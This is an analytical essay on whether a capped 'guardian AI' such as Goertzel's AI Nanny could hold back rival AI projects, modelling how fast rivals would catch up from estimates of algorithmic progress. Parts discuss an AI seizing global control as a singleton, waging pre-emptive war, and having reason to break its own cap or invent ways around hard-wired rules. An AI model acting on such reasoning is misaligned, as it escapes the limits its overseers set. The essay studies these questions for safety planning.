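# Can a guardian AI that stops improving hold back rival AI projects?

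## What is a capped guardian AI, and why would anyone cap it?

A guardian AI is an AI system with the task and the power to prevent others from building dangerous AI. The idea comes from a debate about how humanity could survive machines more capable than people. Most work on AI safety concerns how to give a single system the right goals or keep it confined. A guardian is meant to address the risk that one laboratory might do this well and another, a year later, might not. A capped guardian is one whose general capability the designers fix, or nearly fix, at a level they think they can handle. It would watch for and stop rival projects, meaning any effort by a state, company, group or AI system that could produce an AI able to defeat or evade the guardian.

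The best-known design of this kind is the "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), imagined a machine that would keep the planet under control for a limited time while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity. AGI is software that could handle roughly the whole range of problems that people can. The Singularity is the futurists' name for the moment when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and remakes the world. Goertzel called the machine a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

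### The AI Nanny, item by item

Goertzel offers a sketch of a class of systems, with no claim to a finished design. The machine has four parts:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical
- control of a very large force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings
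- an architecture with explicit goals, which selects whatever actions it calculates will serve those goals best

Its makers would also program in these goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing the goals themselves
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a mandate to step down within 200 years and let an AI more intelligent than itself take over
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
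- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
- a mandate to listen with an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals

The cap is the inhibition against rapid change in general intelligence, and it is looser than it looks because no rate is given for "rapidly". If capability could be measured on a simple numerical scale, a system that improved by 1% a year would be about seven times as capable after 200 years, and one that improved by 5% a year would be about 17,000 times as capable. Either rate might seem slow in any single year. Goertzel surely means something near the low end, since he counts the nanny's inability to make itself dramatically more intelligent as a drawback of the design.

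The starting level of intelligence is also vague. Goertzel wants it to be not too dramatically superhuman, but then suggests a gap like the one between humans and apes, which is large. He relies on that gap when he expects the nanny to notice a smarter machine being built, much as a bright person could supervise a room of chimps.

Two of the mandates are also in tension. One bans threatening technologies, which would include rival AI and any nanotechnology or engineered organism that endangered the nanny's work. The other, against scarcity, covers computers, which a rival project needs most. A nanny that carried out both would have to hand out computing power and police its use.

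Goertzel bases his case for building an AI Nanny on five premises. The first four are empirical claims, which he thinks are likely but not certain. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. People also become less able to monitor what others are developing and to prevent disasters. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would launch a good Singularity with predictably high probability. The fifth premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel dislikes the conclusion he draws from these premises. He calls the nanny odious, but defends it as one might defend government, as an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary.

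A year later, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) loosened the time limit. It describes a nanny of "mildly superhuman" intelligence that would either delay the Singularity until people understood it better or prevent it for ever. Staying ahead of every rival for ever, without improving, is much harder than doing so for 200 years.

### Other plans for the "other AIs" problem

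While Goertzel considered technology in general, Daniel Dewey wrote specifically about AI. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), he supposes that each AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff, a sudden climb to overwhelming capability, that ends in existential catastrophe. The chance of survival then decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. As an illustration, if every project has an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 projects (0.99^100) and about a 5% chance of surviving 300. One very careful project hardly changes these figures unless it also changes what later projects can do.

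Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, which Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, explain as a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale
- an AI-empowered project, in which a human organisation draws its power from AI
- some other decisive technological advantage

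Goertzel's nanny is closest to a sovereign AI, since it runs the world on built-in goals until it hands over control, but it could begin as international coordination. Goertzel thinks either one party could install it by asserting its power without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments could do so by cooperating more closely than they do now. Turchin and colleagues think the main gap in the proposal is that it presupposes control of the world without explaining how the first AI would get it. They suspect that a world government would have to come first.

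According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey's chapter also distinguishes proactive from reactive systems. A proactive AI prevents other AIs from coming into existence, by pre-emptive war if necessary. A reactive AI lets them arise and limits their fast takeoffs or makes those takeoffs safe. Dewey thinks an AI that does not improve itself could gain either kind of advantage. A capped guardian's job is to be proactive, and it has good reason not to wait, because its rivals would become more capable while it stayed the same.

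A guardian that succeeded would be, or would serve, what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, which is about the mildest form a guardian could take. Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to prevent others from catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever. The machine qualifies, however, only if no other entity is powerful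 enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A capped guardian might meet that condition at the start, but it would have to keep meeting it without improving.

Not every guardian needs the intelligence that Goertzel had in mind. Turchin and colleagues set out four levels of AI nanny:

1. A distributed surveillance system, without much intelligence of its own, that enforces a universal ban on self-improving AI.
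2. A data-driven AI, built from neural networks by a large international project, whose strength lies in extensive knowledge and not in quick thinking. It could serve as the brain of the surveillance system. A variant is an "AI king", an uploaded human mind that runs at high speed.
3. An "AI police", a net of narrow AIs that controls the appearance of self-improving AIs and other dangerous entities.
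4. Goertzel's high-intelligence nanny, which they class as a form of superintelligence.

Capping a system at the bottom of this scale sacrifices almost nothing, because it has little intelligence to improve. They think a system at the top would pose the same control problems as any other strong AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks" system in between, strong enough to control research and weak enough for people to control.

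Some more recent plans leave the guardian's job with people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that in the 2000s planned to create the first safe superintelligence, now argues for restraint under human control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research paper on AI governance compares four geopolitical responses to advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one. In that one, humanity builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt to frontier AI development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. Both plans need detection and enforcement, as a guardian does, but neither puts a single machine in charge.

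### Reasons for the cap, and a dispute about what it buys

A cap is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, the successor does the same, and each gain helps produce the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work.

The main reason to cap a guardian AI is that an AI that redesigns itself could drop the goals its makers gave it or come to interpret them differently. Nobody knows how to rule this out over many rounds of redesign. Goertzel sees difficult philosophical and technical problems, engineering problems that no one can yet foresee, and an almost surely irreducible uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. The makers of a capped system still have to get its goals right, but only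 for one machine of roughly known ability, rather than a long line of unknown successors.

A fixed system is also easier to study. What overseers learn about the machine itself in its first year should still hold in its tenth, whereas test results for a self-improving system soon go out of date. Goertzel wants people to get a feel for the nanny before they give it too much power, which makes sense only if it stays the same after they test it. But how easy it is to study depends a lot on how the designers enforce the cap. Turchin and colleagues suggest building the nanny out of many opaque neural-network modules, so that it could not easily improve itself, and making it too large to leak onto the internet. That opacity would also make it harder for people to inspect.

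Another reason for a cap is that if the goals turn out wrong, a less capable machine should do less harm and people should have a better chance of correcting it. This holds for most AI systems, but it is a weak argument for capping a guardian, because the job restores much of the power that the cap removes. Goertzel's nanny has the robots and the cameras whatever its intelligence. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad a whole civilisation goes bad, with no better-run neighbour to invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the case in which somebody spots a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny starts, when it is too late to undo it.

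Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and his co-author Anna Salamon doubted that the cap made the safety problem much smaller. According to Turchin and colleagues' summary, they argued that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel's own list of goals makes this plausible, because two of them raise difficulties that have nothing to do with self-improvement. To avoid whatever a strong majority would oppose, the nanny has to predict how billions of people would judge plans they have never heard of. To prevent threatening technologies, it needs a definition of "threaten" that includes a rival AI but excludes, for example, encrypted phones used by people who want to vote it out of power.

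Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of the objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its friendly goals. He found this wholly implausible because he thinks keeping goals stable under radical self-improvement is the harder task, while the nanny is "merely" a very difficult, very large piece of science and engineering. He is probably right about the ranking, but the easier task could still include most of the harder one. If a safe self-improving AI means solving ten hard problems and a safe nanny means solving eight of them, both sides have a point. Goertzel concedes that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. His fallback is to instruct the nanny to be open-minded about its own errors, though he admits that it could misinterpret that instruction too.

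The cap might not hold. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated "convergent" goals, such as acquiring resources or computing power, that help with almost any aim. Goertzel argued that expecting intelligent machines in general to pursue these goals assumes that something like natural selection produces the machines, and that careful engineering could produce machines that don't pursue them. Muehlhauser replied that designers might hard-wire rules against such behaviour, but a superhuman AI would realise that it could serve its final goals better by inventing a way around the rules. He clarified in the comments that he meant rules outside the machine's explicit goals. His objection therefore doesn't directly apply to Goertzel's nanny, which has keeping the cap among its goals, but the nanny must still weigh that goal against its others. If it has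 a strong mandate to prevent threatening technologies and is about to lose to a rival, it has a reason to break the cap.

### Four things a cap might fix

"Fixed capability" can refer to general intelligence, knowledge, hardware or physical resources, and designers could cap one of these and leave the rest free.

General intelligence is how well the system learns, reasons and plans on problems it has not seen before. It is the only thing Goertzel explicitly caps, and a guardian needs at least this cap to be called capped.

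Knowledge is the facts, models and techniques the system can draw on. Goertzel's nanny would add to it every day through its surveillance feeds. The data-driven nanny of Turchin and colleagues depends on it almost entirely. They imagine a large database of recorded solutions and neural algorithms, together with all existing data about the world and a stream of new data. If designers froze the guardian's knowledge as well, its knowledge of AI research methods would never go beyond those current on its first day.

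More hardware lets the same AI run faster or in more copies, which is how the AI king would get its strength. A hundred copies at ten times the speed do a thousand times the work, even though no copy is smarter than the original. Capping the guardian's intelligence but not its hardware therefore only partly limits what it can get done.

A guardian's physical resources are its robots, sensors, factories, energy and weapons. Goertzel connects his proposed AI nanny to robot factories, so its forces could presumably multiply while its intelligence stayed the same. Such a guardian would get better at raiding data centres it had already found, but not necessarily at working out which ones to raid.

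What a cap has to limit depends on the reason for it. Someone who wants to keep the guardian's goals stable has to limit redesign of its mind, but can let it add robots or update its map of the world's chip factories, since these hardly affect its goals. Someone who fears the guardian's power has to limit such growth too, because that power depends on hardware and physical resources at least as much as on intelligence.

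### The cap binds only one side

Effective compute is a rough measure of an AI's capability, and so of how far ahead a guardian is. It is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A project with twice a rival's computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Lead | The guardian's effective compute divided by that of its strongest rival |
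| Catch-up rate | The factor by which rivals' effective compute grows in a year |
| Parity | The point at which the strongest rival equals the guardian in general capability |
| Detection threshold | The size or capability at which a rival project becomes visible to the guardian |
| Resistance threshold | The capability at which the guardian can no longer stop a rival, which may lie below or above parity |
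| Suppression | Stopping a detected project by law, denial of resources, sabotage or force |
| Compute threshold | A legal limit on the number of calculations (FLOP) used in training, or on the number of AI chips held together |
| Capability freeze | A worldwide halt on AI progress beyond a set level |

A guardian that starts with 100 times the effective compute of its strongest rival has a lead of 100. Its designers have fixed its effective compute, or nearly fixed it, but nothing in the design limits the rival's. Goertzel assumes that technology keeps advancing unless something stops it, and that the intelligence and resources a dangerous project needs keep falling. If he is right, the guardian's task gets harder over its term while its intelligence stays about the same. Turchin and colleagues, listing things that could affect a race between AIs, mention in passing that the others may catch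 up if the leading AI's self-improvement slows down. A capped guardian has slowed down on purpose, so it keeps its position only if it can reduce the catch-up rate to close to one, or else find every rival after it crosses the detection threshold and stop it before it reaches the resistance threshold.

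## How long does a fixed lead last while rivals keep improving?

Suppose the guardian's effective compute stays at a constant level *G* while its strongest rival starts at *R*, so that the lead is *L* = *G*/*R*. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor *a* every year, it reaches *R* × *a*^*T* after *T* years, and parity comes when that equals *G*. Dividing both sides by *R* gives *a*^*T* = *L*, and taking logarithms gives the basic result:

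*T* = ln *L* / ln *a*

The time a fixed lead lasts depends on the logarithm of the lead, so big leads run out sooner than their size suggests. If rivals triple their effective compute every year, a 100-fold lead lasts 4.2 years, and a 10,000-fold lead lasts only twice as long, 8.4 years. Each doubling of the lead adds the time rivals take to double their effective compute, which at this rate is about seven and a half months.

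The table gives the years to parity for three leads and five growth rates. These are illustrations of the formula, not forecasts.

| Lead at the start | 1.2× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

A 100-fold lead lasts for the 200 years of Goertzel's nanny only if rivals grow by less than about 2.3% a year (100^(1/200) ≈ 1.023). A million-fold lead raises the limit to about 7%. If rivals kept tripling every year, the guardian would need a starting lead of about 3 × 10^95.

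Letting the guardian improve slowly hardly extends its lead. If it improves by a factor *g* each year, the lead lasts ln *L* / (ln *a* − ln *g*) years. Against rivals that triple each year, a guardian that improves by 5% a year keeps its lead for 4.4 years instead of 4.2, or about ten extra weeks.

The lead eventually runs out even if rivals' growth slows, as long as the growth rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low. But if growth fades fast enough, rivals may never catch up. Suppose they grow 3-fold in the first year, by the square root of 3 in the second, by the fourth root of 3 in the third, and so on. Their total growth never exceeds 9-fold, so a 100-fold lead lasts for ever. A guardian's prospects therefore depend on both how fast its rivals grow at first and whether that growth persists.

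Parity is also only a convenient marker for when a rival becomes unstoppable. If that happened at a tenth of the guardian's effective compute, a 100-fold lead would in effect be a 10-fold lead, and it would last 2.1 years if the rival's effective compute grew 3× a year.

### What an ordinary leader gains from progress

Leading AI companies have stayed ahead for years while the cost of copying their older models fell sharply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both can happen. It gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and algorithms more efficient.

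More efficient algorithms lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a better model (the performance effect). If algorithms become three times as efficient for everyone, a company with 100 times its rival's budget triples its effective compute, but so does the rival, and the ratio between them stays at 100.

A capped guardian forgoes the performance effect. As its rivals triple each year, its lead shrinks from a factor of 100 to 33, 11, 3.7 and, after four years, 1.2. It also forgoes spending more, the other way leaders pull ahead. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million in computing costs to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later.

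They also discuss performance ceilings, which are similar to the cap on a guardian. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve. Further gains in efficiency mostly helped smaller developers catch up. Unlike that ceiling, which limits everyone, the guardian's cap limits only the guardian, so its rivals can catch up and then keep improving.

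A leader whose model has stopped improving can still run more copies of it than its rivals run of theirs, or run them faster, and Pilz and colleagues suggest using that advantage for defence. The formula leaves this advantage out because it compares only how capable the systems are.

### How fast algorithms improve

Rivals can raise their effective compute by getting more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Efficiency gains are harder to measure, and probably harder for a guardian to prevent, because a better algorithm doesn't need extra floor space or electricity.

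By the standard historical estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests. They fitted scaling laws, which relate performance to the size of a model and its training data, with extra terms for algorithmic progress. The computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

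This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a system that reasons step by step. The method also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date, which is plainly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimate far too high, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. Ho concedes that this objection may be devastating.

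A later estimate, which he also led, is about 6× a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated the effect of computing power alone from Llama models, which Meta released in families with the same training recipe. Capability in these models rose by about 0.168 units each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the best models of their day, capability at a constant level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of progress raised capability as much as multiplying compute by *e*^1.77, or about 6.

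The 0.168 is the weak point because it is an average over just three Llama families. Individually, the families give algorithmic improvement of 5×, 4× and 20× a year, and statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. A 100-fold lead would last 14 months at 50× and would never close at 1×, where algorithms do not improve.

Prices are another kind of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. It estimates that algorithms contributed about 3× a year, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the fall in hardware costs. This estimate covers the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure alongside the 2024 estimate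 and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three numbers are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they come from pre-training data, running costs and one executive's judgement.

### The case for 16× to 60×

The highest of the well-known estimates is also the one that asks the question closest to the guardian's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates progress at the frontier from catch-up. Frontier progress is about how quickly better algorithms push the best models forward. Catch-up is about how quickly the compute needed for some capability falls once somebody has reached it. A capped guardian marks a level that somebody has reached, and its rivals are trying to reach it more cheaply. (MIRI's figure covers efficiency alone, whereas the catch-up rate *a* in the formula also includes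 growth in hardware.)

MIRI's author took a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each reached it with less training compute than any before. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. Repeating this for scores from 5 to 60 gives a dozen rates, with a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title.

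Some of the individual rates are hard to believe. The rate is about 2× a year at a score of 50 but about 30,000× at a score of 45, where the estimate rests on a handful of models released within seven months. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong argued that such results show the method is unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were thought to have made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of compute, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. When the author reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the objection about them.

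Other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data, so later models may look more capable than they are. Newer models also do more of their reasoning when a user asks a question, which shifts some of the computation out of training, and this method doesn't count it.

The author and the critic ended up closer than their argument suggests. After allowing for other evidence, the author expected catch-up of 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. The critic predicted that somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score a year later with about a thirteenth of the compute, but added that this measure would overstate true catch-up. Ho's essay gives a similar best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says the number might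 change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Years a 100-fold lead lasts with constant hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | 4.4 (2.8–7.8) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6× (1–50×) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
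| Epoch AI essay | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) | 2.0 (1.2–6.6) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, overall expectation | 20× (2–200×) | 1.5 (0.9–6.6) |

If a guardian's rivals work in the open, roughly 10× to 20× seems a reasonable central guess. The lower figures mostly leave out later training, distillation or both, and rivals would use both. None of this evidence is strong, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for a 100-fold lead to last 200 years.

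### Adding hardware

The last column of the table assumes that rivals never get more computing power, but in practice they have been getting a lot more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of 4× to 5× a year since 2010 in the compute used to train notable models, and about 3.3× a year in the total stock of AI chips.

Hardware growth and efficiency gains multiply, so if hardware grows 4.5× a year and efficiency improves 3× a year, the combined growth is 13.5× a year. At that rate, a 100-fold lead lasts about 1.8 years. If efficiency improves 10× a year instead, the lead lasts about 1.2 years. These combined rates probably overstate how fast the average rival improves, because the companies with the most money set the trend in training compute.

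Another problem with multiplying the two rates is that it assumes better algorithms help a small project as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time. Most made less than a 2× difference. Restoring them together gave a 7.9× gain over an older design called the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. Even with generous allowances for things they could not test, the researchers could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

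Their explanation is that the biggest improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the LSTM by 7.9× at one level of performance and by 29× at a higher level that takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the improvements they studied give a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as a developer's compute grows.

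At the tiny scale of 10^16 calculations, by contrast, they think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. At that rate, 1.35× a year, a 100-fold lead lasts 15 years. If they are right, a guardian that limits a rival's hardware also slows its algorithmic progress.

The finding needs more support before anyone relies on it. The experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations, and Ho objects to extrapolating to budgets around 100,000 times larger. He also points out that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms. He suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data, which a small project could use too.

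### How big are leads today?

The lead can also be measured in months instead of effective compute. If a follower is where the leader was four months ago and keeps improving as fast as the leader did, a leader that stopped improving today would lose its lead in four months.

Observed leads in AI are about four months long. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. The gap between the leading companies was no wider in late 2025. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, the frontier moved by 0.55 units a year and the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress.

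At a combined growth rate of 13.5× a year, a four-month lag corresponds to about a 2.4-fold lead in effective compute, and a seven-month lag to about a 4.6-fold lead. A 100-fold lead would require a lag of 21 months. The worked examples above therefore assume favorable conditions for the guardian. If a leading company capped its best model today and put it in charge, the model would start with perhaps a two- or threefold lead. To give it a 100-fold lead, the builders would need a long secret head start, a very large share of the world's computing power, or a burst of rapid progress just before they applied the cap.

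Lags between released models are an imperfect guide to how long a guardian's lead would last. Companies hold back some of their strongest systems, so the leader may be further ahead than public comparisons show. Some followers also stay close because they can learn from the leader's products, which a guardian need not offer.

### Would suppressed rivals improve as quickly?

All these rates come from a market in which companies sell their models, researchers change jobs and investors pay for ever larger experiments. A guardian would try to stop most of that, so the rates may be too high for a world with a guardian.

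Some of the measured catch-up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability for far less compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier language model called BERT while needing 3% of its training compute. One commenter on MIRI's post noted that the consequences for governance are less dire if models that take little compute to train depend on high-compute models that somebody else has already trained. Rivals who could not query the guardian or any other frontier model would have nothing new to distil.

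Rivals would still have whatever was available before the guardian took over. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. They also note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers still followed, despite this secrecy, through leaks, staff who changed employers and independent discovery. The guardian's existence would also show rivals that its level of capability is possible, and MIRI lists such proof among the reasons that catching up is quick.

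Research effort may matter more than copying. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in most industries ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research. AI looks similar. They roughly estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year while the staff and computing power devoted to research also grew about 3× a year. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A hidden project with barely enough chips for one training run would therefore struggle to discover anything new.

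Suppose, then, that a guardian could stop its rivals' staff and hardware from growing, without shutting them down. The model in the paper allows a rough calculation of how long the lead would last. Let a rival's efficiency *A* start at 1 and grow at first by a factor *a* a year, and let its growth rate fall in proportion to *A*^*s* as *A* rises. The number *s* says how quickly progress gets harder. The time to parity is then

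*T* = (*L*^*s* − 1) / (*s* ln *a*)

When *s* is close to zero, this reduces to the basic formula. If each year of constant effort yields the same absolute improvement, *s* is 1, and a rival that starts at 3× a year takes 90 years to close a 100-fold lead. If *s* is 0.5, it takes 16 years. The paper's rough figures fit both values because they determine only the ratio between growth in effort and growth in efficiency. Either way, the lead lasts much longer than the 4.2 years it would last if growth stayed at 3× a year. Whether a guardian could hold research effort constant, and what everyone else would lose if it did, are separate problems. The calculation also assumes that people do the research.

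### When AI does the research

A rival with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips can still get more research done if its AI systems become better researchers. If this recursive self-improvement raises research output faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress speeds up without any new hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this a software intelligence explosion. It would let rivals catch up with the guardian faster, possibly much faster.

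Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to become self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running version of the benchmark scale described above. On their rough calibration, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is only about 9%, but they think the figure has been rising.

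The table applies the formula to different strengths of feedback to show how much the guardian's position depends on this number. Stronger feedback lowers *s*, which reaches zero at the threshold and is negative beyond it. The table assumes that staff and hardware stay constant and that growth starts at 3× a year. The ranges come from the two values of *s* used above.

| Research productivity gained per index point | Years a 100-fold lead lasts |
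| --- | --- |
| None | 16 to 90 |
| 9%, the rough current estimate | 7 to 13 |
| About 15%, the threshold | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.3 to 3.0 |

Even feedback well below the threshold removes most of the benefit of holding research effort constant. The exact years are unreliable because the calibration is uncertain. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 company post saying that the share of OpenAI's research compute used by AI systems to write code internally grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the 3× they assume, which would mean that each unit of effort achieves less.

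Direct evidence on productivity is also hard to interpret. Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4 times. Both are self-reported impressions, and getting more done in a day does not necessarily mean making proportionally more discoveries.

Eth and Davidson are more inclined to expect an explosion once AI can do all of the work. In their simple economic model, too, an explosion requires efficiency to improve faster than research effort grows, and they think it probably does. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every 6 months, or 4× a year, based on training efficiency doubling every 8 months and the cost of running models halving every 4. But a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and each new model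 may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so both obstacles could shrink. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could produce far more advanced systems within months on the same hardware.

Ho thinks there is evidence both for and against an intelligence explosion. Earlier analyses, including this one, assumed that software progress was slower than he now believes, and correcting that makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored the possibility that the largest gains need larger training runs, which would make one less likely. A guardian that controls chips would be better able to hold back rivals if scale matters as much as Gundlach and colleagues think.

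Goertzel wanted a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, and a rival would probably be able to automate AI research before it reached that level, so rivals would gain on the guardian fastest just before they caught up. Suppose that a guardian starts with a lead of 100 over rivals that grow 3× a year, and that once the lead is down to 10, automation lets them make three years' progress in one, or 27× a year. The lead would fall to 10 in 2.1 years and disappear in a little over eight more months. A guardian that measured its lead once a year could be ten times ahead at one check and behind at the next.

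## Can a guardian that has stopped learning recognise a dangerous project?

Goertzel heard the complaint that his AI Nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He replied by comparing the Nanny to a bright person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps, where the chimps stand for people.

The complaint was about a technology smarter than the nanny, but the reply is about people, who are less smart than the nanny. The reply does cover the early part of a project, when people are still the ones building the smarter machine. A guardian that understood AI research far better than they did might see where their work was heading before they did.

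The reply fails if the gap between the guardian and the builders closes. Unlike chimps, people get better at engineering while they are supervised, and they build tools that help them think. A rival project that had nearly caught up with the guardian would leave much of its design work to its own AI, so the guardian would be judging the ideas of a mind about as capable as itself. The analogy would be fairer if somebody replaced a few of the chimps with engineers every year. Goertzel partly admits the problem elsewhere in his essay, where he argues that the nanny would have no competitors of similar power and intelligence unless someone managed to sneak past its defences and create one.

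The guardian could also see a project and fail to recognise that it is dangerous. Suppose its makers teach it that a dangerous AI takes at least 10^26 calculations to train (an arbitrary figure), and it then learns nothing more. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, a training run of 10^23 calculations could produce the same AI three years later. The guardian could have a complete record of that run and still class it as harmless, so better surveillance would not help.

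### Why inspectors need to do research

The closest worked-out precedent is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. In January 1946 a board of five consultants began to work out for the US government how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the board. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, who came from business. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and the Department of State published their work.

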